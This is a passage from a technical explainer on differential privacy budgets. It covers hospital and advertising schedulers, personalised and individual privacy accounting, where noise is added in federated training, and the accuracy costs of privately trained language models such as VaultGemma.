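maximise the sum of w_i x_i, subject to the sum of d_ij x_i being at most c_j in every block.

Finding the best allocation soon becomes impractical as tasks are added. With seven blocks, an exact solver could not finish once there were more than 200 tasks. DPack ranks each task by its value divided by its total demand, which is the sum of the shares it would use of the remaining budget in each block it requests. In tests small enough to check, DPack came within 23% of the best possible result.

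DPack would not let the hospitals train more models, because their budget can fit any two of the three models but never all three. DPack helps when tasks differ a lot in how much data they need. In tests designed to vary this, it ran up to 2.6 times as many tasks as PrivateKube's rule. On the Amazon workload, where 63% of tasks requested a single block, the two performed about equally well.

Tholoniat and colleagues had no production records of private training tasks, so they adapted one month of Alibaba's computing job records. They converted each job's memory use into an ε and its network traffic into a number of blocks. On this workload, DPack ran 1.3 to 1.7 times as many tasks as PrivateKube's rule. The conversion is a guess, as they acknowledge, so these figures are weak evidence of what a real company or hospital would gain.

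The loss of fairness under DPack is harder to judge. In one run, 90% of the tasks completed under PrivateKube's rule were modest, meaning they had asked for no more than their fair share, compared with 60% under DPack. But DPack completed 45% more tasks overall, so it completed only slightly fewer modest tasks, 87 for every 90 under PrivateKube's rule. The paper's introduction describes the same percentages as shares of all the modest tasks submitted, which would mean a much larger loss, but the detailed results support the first reading.

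Both schedulers treat each task separately, so someone with many small tasks can crowd out everyone else. In *DPBalance*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study this problem in federated learning as a service, where a platform lets outside analysts train models on many people's devices. In their example, Alice and Bob each want to train two models on the same two blocks. Bob's are slightly smaller, so both PrivateKube's rule and DPack run his two and neither of hers, although running one model each was also possible.

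DPBalance measures shares by analyst and has a setting that trades efficiency for fairness. Liu and colleagues simulated 100 devices, each with its own budget between 1 and 1.5. DPBalance was on average 1.4 to 3.5 times as efficient and 1.4 to 24 times as fair as other schedulers, depending on the setting and the scheduler it was compared with. Moving the setting from pure efficiency towards fairness cut total efficiency by 38% and raised total fairness by 119%. Liu and colleagues defined efficiency mainly by how much budget the analysts received, which can differ from how many useful models the analysts trained, and they did not report model accuracy.

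### Budgets kept on each device

The schedulers described so far rely on one operator that sees every request. On the web, thousands of companies want results about the same people but don't coordinate. Advertisers, for example, want to know which adverts lead to purchases. The web standards body W3C is developing a way for browsers to measure this without tracking people, and future versions may also supply data for training models that place adverts.

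*Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) puts the filters in the browser. Each browser divides its records into periods, such as weeks, and keeps a separate filter for each advertiser in each period. When someone buys shoes, the shop can ask the browser which of its adverts they saw. The browser deducts budget only from the weeks in which they saw a relevant advert, and leaves out any week whose budget has run out. It must also hide how much budget remains, because that would reveal what the person had seen. Cookie Monster gave results 1.16 to 2.88 times as accurate as a version of Google's system with a comparable guarantee.

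*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in using separate filters for each advertiser. Suppose a shoe shop and a hat shop bid for the same advertising space, and both base their bids on earlier measurements. The advert that someone sees then depends on what both shops have learned. When the hat shop measures its next campaign, its results can reflect some of the shoe shop's information. The hat shop can therefore learn more about a person than its own budget allows, even if the two never cooperate. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the excess grows in proportion to the number of other advertisers.

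Adding an overall limit on top of the separate budgets creates another leak. If advertisers ask a follow-up question only when their first result is high, the shared budget runs out more often when the true figure is high. A newcomer whose request fails can then infer that the figure is more likely to be high.

Tholoniat and colleagues therefore base the guarantee on one budget per device and period, covering all advertisers together. Leaks between advertisers then don't weaken the guarantee, because the shared budget counts everything any of them learns. But one company can use up the budget for everyone. In their tests, the shared budget was 8 and each advertiser could use up to 1, so a dishonest site could exhaust the budget in a single visit by sending the visitor through eight fake shops.

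The Big Bird system gives each site a quota and lets each user action, such as a click, open quotas for only two or three new sites. To succeed, an attacker provably needs many real actions by real people, however many fake sites it owns. Quotas that are too tight can hurt honest advertisers. On advertising data from 1.4 million devices, a quota of 0.5 for each site that showed adverts raised the typical error from 5.2% to 14%, while a quota of 2 had no effect. The draft web standard, which was going through wide review in August 2026, has adopted Big Bird's method.

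### A patient who comes back every month

The twelve-month example assumed one visit per patient. If a patient with kidney disease comes every month, each block's budget protects only that month's visits. After models A and B, the guarantee for all of her records together is 12 × 1 + 6 × 1.5 = 21. Once the hospitals have spent every block's budget, it is 36. A patient who came only in January has a total of at most 3.

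PrivateKube can instead create one block per person, so that all of a patient's records share one budget. If each model also limits the total contribution of her records, model A uses ε = 1 of her budget and model B uses 1.5, however often she visits. That leaves at most ε = 0.5 for model C.

The disadvantage is that her new records join a block whose budget is mostly used up. After a few more models, the hospitals can no longer train on any of her data, including next year's blood tests. They would gradually lose their long-standing patients from the training data, and with them much of the information about how the disease develops.

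### Two hospitals with separate ledgers

Suppose a woman attends two of the four hospitals, and each keeps its own ledger with a limit of ε = 3 per patient. Each hospital can correctly report that it kept to its limit, but her total privacy loss could be 6, or 12 if she attended all four.

The flaw in the advertisers' separate budgets could also affect hospitals, although *Big Bird* proves it only for budgets assigned to parties that receive results, not to parties that hold data. If one hospital publishes a model and another uses it to decide whom to test, the second hospital's new records partly reflect the first one's patients. Someone who sees only the second hospital's results might then learn more about the woman than that hospital's limit of 3 is meant to allow. The combined limit of 6 would still hold, because it covers the results of both hospitals.

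The hospitals could avoid this by keeping a shared ledger, but they would need to identify the patients they have in common, for example through private set intersection. If they can't, they could each lower their limit to 0.75 so that no patient's total exceeds 3. That would be wasteful if few patients attend more than one hospital, because the rest would have only a quarter of the budget they could have had.

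### Renewing a budget each year

The hospitals can give each new year's records a fresh budget, because no earlier model has used them. If they refill the budget of old records, the privacy losses add up, because anyone who kept the earlier models can combine them with the new ones. If the hospitals refilled a block's budget of 3 every January, the total could reach 30 over ten years, enough to let an observer's odds about a patient change by a factor of about ten trillion.

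Some designs have included such refills. In Interoperable Private Attribution, an advertising proposal from Meta and Mozilla, an advertiser that uses up its budget must wait for the system to refresh it, which Tholoniat and colleagues say might happen daily. If each day's budget were 1 and the same records stayed in use for a month, the total budget spent on them could reach about 30.

A safer way to have some budget available each year is to spread one budget over the time the hospitals keep the data. Luo and colleagues offer a version of PrivateKube that does this. With a budget of 3 and a ten-year retention period, it would unlock 0.3 a year, and any unused budget would remain available. This version no longer guarantees that a modest task can start immediately, but the total never exceeds 3.

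Privacy loss adds up for a patient who keeps coming back, even if new records get a fresh budget. Suppose each year's records form one block with a budget of ε = 3, and every model limits each patient's whole contribution. What the models can reveal about whether a patient visited in 2026 is then limited to ε = 3. But if she has diabetes, the diagnosis probably appears in every year's records, so after ten years the limit for that fact is 30. The hospitals could honestly promise "ε = 3 per patient per year", but shortening that to "ε = 3 per patient" would be misleading.

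## Budgets that differ from person to person and institution to institution

A limit of "ε = 3 per patient per year" applies equally to a patient who would happily publish her blood pressure and one who has told nobody about her diagnosis. Each training step also uses up the same amount of both patients' budgets, although the model may reveal far more about one than the other. Researchers have addressed these problems with two techniques that are easy to confuse because both go by names such as "individual" or "personalised" privacy. **Chosen budgets** let people set different limits for themselves, while **individual accounting** gives everyone the same limit and tracks how much of it each person has used.

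### Sampling less often or clipping harder

The simplest way to respect everyone's choice is to train under the strictest one. If one patient in 10,000 wants ε = 1 and the rest would accept 3, the model is trained at ε = 1 for everyone, with more noise than almost all the patients required. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) presents two changes to private gradient descent that avoid this.

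The **Sample** method puts people with smaller privacy budgets in fewer batches. A person's ε is roughly proportional to their probability of being in a batch, so someone who chose ε = 1 should appear about half as often as someone who chose ε = 2. If the 10,000 patients split evenly between these two budgets and the average batch size is still 100, the sampling rates are about 0.67% and 1.33%.

The **Scale** method samples everyone equally but clips the gradients of people with smaller privacy budgets to a shorter length. The noise in a batch is the same for everyone, so it hides a short gradient better than a long one. Under the formula for ρ, a patient with ε = 2 can contribute a gradient about 1.97 times as long as one from a patient with ε = 1.

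Boenisch and colleagues tested both methods on standard image datasets. They randomly gave 34% of the training images a budget of 1, 43% a budget of 2 and 23% a budget of 3. The table shows the share of test images that the models classified correctly.

| Images | Everyone at ε = 1 | Sample | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 83.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
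| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 52.8% | 57.9% | 58.0% |

The gain shrinks when more people are cautious. With 54% of the images at ε = 1 and only 9% at ε = 3, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was just under 57%. The gain was also small, at most 0.6 percentage points, for an existing language model adapted under looser budgets of ε = 5 to 10.

The different budgets did lead to different levels of protection. In a model trained with half the images at ε = 10 and half at ε = 20, a membership inference attack scored 0.537 on the first group and 0.581 on the second. Random guessing would score 0.5, so neither group was very exposed.

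### What a single threshold achieves

Training under the strictest budget is a weak baseline for judging personalised budgets, because the hospitals could simply leave out the one patient who wants much more privacy than everyone else. In *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, Cyffers and Ziani (2026) ask how much personalisation improves on leaving such patients out.

They study the problem of estimating an average, such as a mean blood pressure, after rescaling the readings to lie between −½ and ½. The simple method picks a threshold τ, drops everyone whose budget is below it, and gives everyone else ε = τ. If n_τ people remain, the expected squared error is at most

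1/(4n_τ) + 2/(τ n_τ)².

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from the noise. Suppose one of the 10,000 patients insists on ε = 0.01 and the others accept ε = 1. Applying 0.01 to everyone gives an error of 0.000225. Excluding that patient and using ε = 1 for the rest gives 0.000025, a ninth as much.

The personalised method keeps everyone but gives cautious people's readings less weight. If w_i is the weight of person i, with all the weights adding up to 1, the noise has to be in proportion to the largest value of w_i/ε_i. Choosing the best weights can only improve on the threshold. Cyffers and Ziani prove limits on the improvement:

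- If some people need no protection at all and the rest share one budget, the threshold's error is at most twice that of the personalised method.
- If there are two finite budgets, it is at most four times as large.
- If there are m different budgets among n people, it is at most m² or (1 + log₂ n)² times as large, whichever is smaller, and some cases come within a constant factor of that.

A factor of four can equal the benefit of four times as much data, but large gains occur only with an unusual mix of people. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio reaches 1.95 with 10,000 people at ε = 0.001 and 12 who need no protection, and it falls quickly towards 1 as the mix changes. With 10,000 patients and the same 34–43–23 split as in the image experiments, personalisation could reduce the error of an average by less than 0.1%, because nearly all of the error is sampling error, which changing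 the budgets cannot remove.

Their worst-case construction has 13 budgets, each half the one before and chosen by twice as many people, for 8,191 people in all. The threshold's squared error is about 34 times that of the personalised method. Its typical error is 0.71 on a scale only 1 wide, which makes the answer useless, while the personalised method's typical error of 0.12 allows at least a rough estimate.

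These proofs cover only averages. Training adds noise to thousands of numbers at thousands of steps, so noise matters more than it does in a single average. This may be why Boenisch and colleagues found a gain of five points. Cyffers and Ziani conjecture that their conclusion extends to other tasks, but nobody knows the best possible personalised method even for linear regression.

As a side effect, the threshold removes cautious patients from hospital data. If people with HIV tend to choose strict budgets, the average will describe everyone else. Giving their readings less weight instead of excluding them skews the average in the same way, but less. Most research, including the image experiments with random budgets, assumes that people's choice of budget is unrelated to their data.

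The same correlation means that a choice of budget can reveal something about the person or institution making it. Hiding the choices as thoroughly as the records would defeat the purpose of having different budgets, because everyone would then get at most twice the strictest ε, a known result that Cyffers and Ziani prove in their paper. Boenisch and colleagues instead suggest keeping the choices confidential. Whoever trains the model already holds the records and can also know the budgets, while outsiders see only the model.

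### Budgets set by institutions

In a federation, each hospital may choose its own privacy budget. One with a strict ethics committee might set ε = 0.2 for each patient's record, while another of the same size accepts 0.8. If each hospital adds its own noise before sending an update, the first has to add about four times as much as the second. A hospital four times as large could offer ε = 0.2 with about the same noise in its average gradient as the hospital that accepts 0.8.

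A server that picks hospitals by dataset size ignores differences in their privacy budgets and may often pick very noisy updates. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) calculate selection probabilities that account for both noise and data. A hospital that is selected more often has to spread its budget over more updates, which makes each one noisier, and the method balances this against the value of the extra updates. It improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 10% over existing selection methods.

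If the server picks a hospital half as often, that hospital's patients count half as much in the error the model is trained to reduce. A hospital whose ethics committee sets a strict privacy budget could therefore end up with a model that fits its own patients less well.

A hospital could also base its budget on measured risk. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, first coarsen the records so that at least five people share each combination of age band, year and cancer type. Someone who knows these details about a patient in a group of five has a one in five chance of picking out her record. The workflow averages this risk over all of a client's groups:

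risk = (1/N) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_N),

where N is the number of groups and n_i the number of people in group i. The server then adds noise to each client's update in proportion to the client's risk.

They tried this on 50,000 synthetic cancer records, split by country into ten "clients". The average error in predicting a severity score was 0.578 without noise, 0.847 with the same noise for everyone and 0.836 with personalised noise. But the standard deviation between runs was about 0.27, so the difference of 0.011 is not evidence of an improvement. The test was unlikely to show one, because the countries' risks ranged only from 0.117 to 0.121.

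Another problem is that the design gives every country practically the same protection, whatever its measured risk. The server is trusted and outsiders see only the average of the noisy updates, so the noise added to China's update hides Australia's contribution just as well as China's. The workflow also clips all updates to the same length. To give riskier clients more protection, the server would have to clip their updates more tightly or weight them less, as the Scale method does for individuals.

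Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García did not calculate ε and left stricter privacy levels to later work. With their noise multiplier of 0.05 and five rounds, the formulas for ρ give an ε of more than 1,200 for a country's whole dataset. One patient's actual privacy loss may be far smaller, but an ε that large provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. Tying budgets to measured risk is reasonable, but this experiment doesn't yet support it.

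### One limit, tracked person by person

Standard accounting assumes that every patient's gradient is as long as the clipping limit allows. Many are much shorter, and a short gradient reveals less. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, charge each person for the actual length. If the noise has standard deviation s, patient i's loss in one step is

ρ_i = (length of patient i's clipped gradient)² / (2s²).

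The system adds up these losses separately for each patient. Before every step, it leaves out any patient whose total would exceed the limit and continues training with the rest. This acts as a privacy filter for each patient. The filter is named after Rényi differential privacy, but with Gaussian noise it simply adds up ρ.

Suppose the hospitals set the limit at ε = 1, or ρ = 0.0175. They clip gradients to length 1 and add enough noise for 100 steps under standard accounting, so s is about 53. The three patients below are invented, and for simplicity their gradients stay the same length throughout.

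| Patient | Gradient length | Share of budget used per step | Steps before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 68, with a typical form of the disease | 0.2 | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| Bernd, 59, with one odd blood result | 0.5 | 0.25% | 400 |
| Carla, 24, with a very rare form | 3, clipped to 1 | 1% | 100 |

Under standard accounting, training stops after 100 steps for all three. With the filter, Carla leaves at that point, but Bernd and Anna can stay. Privacy loss is proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so Anna's gradient, a fifth as long as Carla's, uses a twenty-fifth as much budget.

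Carla leaves first because her record has a larger gradient, meaning it would change the model more. The model has been trained on hundreds of patients like Anna and already predicts her risk well, so her record hardly changes it. Its prediction for Carla is far off, and few other records push it in the same direction as hers. The records that could improve the model most therefore tend to use up their budgets soonest, and the additional steps draw mainly on patients whose risk it already predicts well.

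The gains are correspondingly modest. On MNIST, Feldman and Zrnic raised accuracy from 93.3% to 93.6% at ε = 0.3 and from 94.6% to 94.9% at ε = 0.5, and found no benefit at ε = 1. The filter helped much more when they deliberately set the clipping limit 50% too high, which leaves many people with unused budget. Accuracy at ε = 0.3 then rose from 84.5% to 92.3%. This matters for federations because they often can't find the best clipping limit when nobody can experiment on all the data.

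Feldman and Zrnic prove that the common limit still holds, even though removing someone because of her record might seem to leak information about her. Whether Carla is still in training depends only on her own record and the noisy results so far. Given those results, adding or deleting her record can't change whether Anna or Bernd takes part. Each hospital could therefore keep the totals for its own patients, although a woman with records at two hospitals would have two totals.

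The totals are sensitive because a high one suggests an unusual patient. The hospitals can therefore show Carla her own total but shouldn't publish it. They also couldn't have promised Anna her low total in advance, because it depends on what her record turned out to contain. Her guarantee is the common limit of ε = 1.

Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, tightened the accounting. In one setting with Gaussian noise, their filter allows 495 steps, compared with 420 for the earlier one. They also tested their method on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, with a model that recognises 25 acute conditions. They compared groups such as patients with and without pneumonia, or with and without a heart attack.

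Before the filter began removing people, the groups with the lowest privacy losses also had the most accurate predictions. Afterwards, privacy losses became more equal, but predictions improved for the group whose predictions were already best and got worse for the others. Overall accuracy barely changed when the training settings were well chosen. In the invented example, Carla would get the same privacy guarantee as Anna but a model that is worse at recognising her disease.

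Chosen budgets can be combined with individual accounting. Boenisch and colleagues repeated the MNIST test at ε = 0.3 but raised the limit to 0.31 for half the images. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.2%, though the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

### When other people's choices change the risk

*Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the Sample method, a person's protection depends on the ε everyone else picks as well as the ε she picks herself.

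The method keeps the average batch size fixed, so if many people choose strict budgets and their data appears in fewer batches, the others' data has to appear in more. The system then adjusts the noise so that everyone's chosen ε still holds at the agreed δ. But a single pair of ε and δ describes only one point on a curve, because any training procedure also satisfies other pairs, such as a smaller ε with a larger δ. Two procedures that match at one point can differ widely elsewhere, and an attacker can exploit the whole curve.

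Kaiser and colleagues measured the risk as an attacker's advantage, meaning the share of members an attack correctly flags minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags. For people with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹², the largest possible advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending only on the budgets of the others. It was highest when these people were a small minority among others with stricter budgets.

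The effect also appeared in real attacks. In nine of ten test settings, including several with medical images, the measured risk changed significantly with the mix of budgets. The exception was the full MNIST dataset.

Someone could create such a mix on purpose. An organisation that promised people only an upper limit could give everyone except one target a much stricter budget, or a group of participants could coordinate their choices. In a test on credit card records, Kaiser and colleagues kept the target at ε = 32 and lowered everyone else's budget from 32 to 4. Of the 1,000 people they targeted in turn, 62% became more vulnerable, although every formal guarantee still held. The test favoured the attacker, who controlled all the other budgets. Kaiser and colleagues also chose a very small δ to make the effect easier to measure, so it may be weaker in ordinary use.

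They propose adding a third number, Δ̄, to the promise alongside ε and δ. It would limit how far a participant's whole risk curve may differ from the one she would have if everybody had chosen her budget. If the mix of budgets would break that limit, the organisation could add public data to change the mix, or switch to clipping.

Switching to clipping looks like the better option. Under the Scale method, the curve depends on the ratio of the noise to a person's own clipping limit, so other people's choices don't affect it. Kaiser and colleagues still measured a slight trend in attacks on models trained this way, but it was about a tenth as strong. They say that sampling tends to produce better models. In Boenisch and colleagues' experiments, however, the two methods were almost equally accurate, and clipping was slightly ahead on all four additional tasks. Four hospitals that want to offer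 a choice of budgets would lose little accuracy by using clipping from the start.

### Can choosing a larger ε be informed consent?

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A patient who ticks "ε = 3" on a form makes an unambiguous choice, but she may not understand what she has agreed to, in which case her consent is not informed.

That is partly a problem of presentation. The form could tell a patient that if someone thinks there is a 1% chance her record was used, seeing the model could raise that to at most 2.7% if she chooses ε = 1, and at most 17% if she chooses ε = 3. Patients agree to operations without understanding the surgery, as long as they understand what could happen to them. Offering two or three privacy levels and explaining the consequences of each could meet that standard.

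Under the Sample method, this explanation would still be incomplete, because her actual risk depends on choices other patients have yet to make. The 17% is still a valid upper limit (apart from the small allowance δ), but the hospitals could tell her how much those choices might affect her risk only if they used clipping or promised a limit such as Δ̄.

Whether the patient chooses freely depends on what she is offered in return. A larger ε helps the hospitals build a better model but brings her little direct benefit, so she has little reason to choose it. If an insurer offered a discount for ε = 10, people short of money would be most likely to accept and would end up with the weakest protection. Boenisch and colleagues recommend explaining the risks openly and having a regulator make sure that even the least cautious people get sufficient protection. Such a minimum would limit the harm from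 a careless or pressured choice.

The form should also explain that if she later chooses a smaller budget, it can protect her only in future models. It would still have to state the purpose, because her choice of ε doesn't show whether she agrees to, for example, a model for life insurers. The hospitals could reasonably treat that choice as part of her consent, but not all of it.

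## What the limits cost in accuracy, and who bears the cost

A smaller ε means more noise, and more noise usually means a worse model. How much worse depends on who adds the noise.

Suppose the four hospitals want to publish an average of values between 0 and 1 for their 10,000 patients, such as the share who smoke. The number of patients is public. They use the **Laplace mechanism**, which needs no δ and adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 times the sensitivity divided by ε. One patient can change the sum of the values by at most 1, so the sensitivity of the sum is 1. At ε = 1, the noise added to the sum therefore has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

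With central noise, one party sees the exact sum and adds noise to it once. Dividing the noisy sum by 10,000 gives an average whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.00014.

With **institutional noise**, each hospital adds noise to its own sum before sending it. One patient can still change that sum by 1, so each hospital has to add the full amount of noise. The four random numbers partly cancel, so the noise in the combined sum is √4 = 2 times the noise from one hospital. The average then has noise of 0.00028.

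With **local noise**, each patient adds noise to their own value before anyone sees it. There are now 10,000 random numbers, which together are √10,000 = 100 times as large as one, so the noise in the average is 0.014. In general, if m parties each add noise and there are n patients,

standard deviation of the average = √(2m) / (nε).

The same formula gives the number of patients needed to bring the noise down to 0.01.

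| Who adds the noise | Noise with 10,000 patients, ε = 1 | Patients needed for 0.01 at ε = 1 | Patients needed for 0.01 at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central party | 0.00014 | 142 | 1,415 |
| Each of four hospitals | 0.00028 | 283 | 2,829 |
| Each patient | 0.014 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |

Making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many patients with central noise and a hundred times as many with local noise.

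These figures leave out sampling error, which can be as large as 0.005 for a share among 10,000 patients. That is far more than the noise in the first two rows, so when computing a single average, each hospital can add its own noise with little effect on accuracy. Noise matters much more in training, where the hospitals would need roughly twice as many patients to make up for doubling the noise.

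### Central noise without a central party

Adding noise centrally gives the best accuracy, but somebody has to see the exact total. Capano and colleagues compare three ways to get the same accuracy without trusting anyone with that total.

Hospitals training a model together lose the least accuracy when each adds only part of the noise. If there are four hospitals and the total needs Gaussian noise with variance σ², each adds independent noise with variance σ²/4 and sends its update through secure aggregation, which reveals only the total. The individual updates don't have enough noise to be safe, but nobody sees them, and the total has the required amount.

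The weakness is that each hospital knows its own noise and can subtract it from the result. If up to t of n hospitals might pool what they know, the others' noise has to be sufficient by itself, so each hospital must add

variance = σ² / (n − t).

If one of four hospitals might cheat, each adds noise with variance σ²/3, and the standard deviation of the total noise rises by 15%. If three might collude, each has to add the full σ², and the standard deviation doubles, as it does with institutional noise. Distrust can therefore increase the noise by a factor of at most two for four hospitals and ten for 100 phones.

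Another option is a helper server that generates the noise but never sees the result. It encrypts the noise and sends it to the servers that add up the updates. The helper must not pass the noise on to anyone who sees the result. Capano and colleagues estimate that using the helper lengthens federated training by about 10%.

Finally, several servers can generate the noise jointly by multi-party computation, so that nobody knows it. This removes the need for the helper and for extra noise, but generating one random number this way takes about a thousand times as long as on one machine.

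Capano and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 100 clients per round drawn from 1,000. Without noise, the network classified 96.6% of digits correctly after ordinary training and 92.3% after federated training.

| Method | Correct at ε = 1 | Correct at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data, central noise | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Fully encrypted training on pooled data, central noise | 95.6% | 96.5% |
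| Federated, central noise | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Federated, partial noise, up to half the clients collude | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| Federated, partial noise, all but one client collude | 15.2% | 72.7% |
| Federated, each client adds full noise | 39.6% | 69.6% |

Federated training lowers accuracy by 4.3 points because the data is kept apart, and adding central noise at ε = 1 lowers it by another 5.2 points. When each client has to protect its data on its own, the model gets most digits wrong.

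Fully encrypted training avoids nearly all of that loss but is very slow. Two servers processed a batch of 500 encrypted images in 6.5 seconds without differential privacy. Adding it raised the time to almost 21 minutes, because the servers had to compute and clip a separate gradient for every image while the gradients stayed encrypted. Clipping alone took 12 minutes, whereas each client in federated learning clips its own unencrypted gradients in a fraction of a second.

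A round of federated training took 0.25 seconds with partial noise and 3.1 seconds when the servers generated the noise jointly. Capano and colleagues call the slower method impractical for federated learning. That seems too pessimistic for four hospitals training a similarly small model. On a fast local network, a thousand rounds would take 52 minutes with joint noise, compared with four minutes with partial noise. Between distant servers, the slower method would take perhaps eight hours. Hospitals that train one model a year could accept that delay, but the method would be too slow for a network with billions of weights, because each weight needs its own random number at every step.

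### More people for the same accuracy

Noise also puts a price on the size of the model. In private gradient descent, clipping limits the average gradient to a length of C, however many weights the model has, but every weight receives its own noise. With M weights and a batch of B people, the noise has a total length of about

σC√M / B.

Suppose σ is 4 and a batch contains 100 patients. The noise is then 0.4 times as long as the longest possible average gradient for a model with 100 weights, and four times as long for a model with 10,000. The model can still learn, though more slowly, because the noise points in a new random direction at each step while the useful signal keeps roughly the same direction. Small models and large batches therefore suit private training.

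Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its developers add weights, data and computation. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise. They used the results to work out the best way to train under any given privacy budget, number of people and amount of computation, assuming that each person contributes one passage of 512 tokens.

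The best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, but McKenna and colleagues found that the best ratio for private training with ε between 1 and 10 was usually between 1,000 and 100,000. These tokens include repeats, so part of the increase comes from processing the same people's text many times.

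Repetition helps only up to a point. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the error no longer fell noticeably beyond about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, with a model of 114 million weights. To reduce it further, the developers would have had to recruit more people or accept a larger ε. In ordinary training, more computation continues to reduce the error even at very large scales.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a private model with a billion weights well would require data from one billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Earlier work they cite suggests that the same amount of computation could train an ordinary model with 20 billion weights on two billion examples. The private model therefore needs ten times as many examples per weight.

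A developer who sets a very loose privacy budget (a large ε) to preserve accuracy can still lose accuracy to the noise, while gaining almost no formal privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference. Yet the ratio of text to weights in the best training run at ε = 1,000 was closer to the best ratio at ε = 1 than to the best ratio without noise.

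Privacy noise can conflict with data minimisation, because a model trained with noise needs more records to reach the same accuracy. In the earlier example, doctors needed a model that catches 84% of cases, and 6,000 patients were enough without noise. Suppose that with noise at ε = 1, the model catches 78% of cases when trained on 6,000 patients and 82% when trained on 10,000. The private model then misses the target even with 4,000 records that the ordinary model didn't need. The necessary number of records, n*, therefore depends on ε as well as on the performance target.

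The hospitals could look for more partners, but that would bring more people's records into training. They could raise ε, but that would weaken everyone's privacy guarantee. Or they could accept a model that catches fewer cases, which would leave some patients undiagnosed.

Some increases in n* are avoidable, though. With local noise, the hospitals would need 20,000 patients to reach a noise level that they could reach with 142 using secure aggregation and partial noise. A controller that claimed to need the other 19,858 people's data would have to explain why it couldn't use the better method. Where to add noise is therefore partly a question of data minimisation.

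Data from other sources can also replace some personal records. According to Google Research's *Synthetic and federated*, all the language models in Google's phone keyboard that learn from users' typing now train with federated learning and differential privacy, and they start from models Google pre-trained partly on synthetic text from larger language models. The models then have less to learn during the noisy training steps. Google also has an enormous number of users and needs only small models, and private training loses the least accuracy under these conditions.

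### A language model trained privately from scratch

Google used the scaling laws to train *VaultGemma*, a one-billion-weight model whose guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers shortened the sequences to free up computation for larger batches. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, spread over 2,048 chips. Training processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, using each sequence roughly four times on average. This is about 53,000 tokens per weight, well within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend.

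The developers compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test (percentage correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
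| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. On trivia, the private model answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3. The gap is small on questions about social situations, but this is only weakly encouraging because each question has three possible answers and neither model scores far above the 33% expected from guessing.

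Noise may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the recipe for Gemma 2, which is a generation older than Gemma 3. But the trivia result is what we would expect from the guarantee. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* explains that the model essentially cannot supply a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can usually supply one that appears in many. The guarantee applies equally to private facts, such as a patient's diagnosis, and harmless ones, such as a minor poet's birthplace.

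For the same reason, giving up accuracy adds little protection for text that recurs. Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on passages that appear at least five times in a public collection of text, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with twice as many weights. Google had detected no memorisation, but it had sampled passages evenly from the training data, where most passages are rare.

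A guarantee covering everything a person contributed would reduce accuracy more. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* explains that such a guarantee requires significantly more noise than protecting single examples, and that the problem gets worse as the model grows. VaultGemma's scores are therefore an optimistic estimate of how well a language model with ε = 2 per person could perform.

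Private pre-training has remained rare. Noor and colleagues wanted a privately pre-trained model for their November 2026 study and chose VaultGemma, which was by then more than a year old. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented at a conference in June, Sinha (2026) also used VaultGemma as the proof that differential privacy works at production scale. Sinha concentrated on how companies can privately adapt existing models to their own data, which is much cheaper than private pre-training.

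### Rare facts

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a private model has failed to learn a fact, it tends to make something up rather than leave the fact out.

In one test, several models were given the titles of Wikipedia articles and asked to write the text. A second language model split each result into single claims and checked them against the real article. On 231 science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. An ordinary Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma scored 50.3%, so Gemma 3's newer recipe doesn't account for the difference, although the Gemma 2 model is twice VaultGemma's size. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, about the same as VaultGemma, even though it was released before any of the articles were written and so couldn't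 have trained on them.

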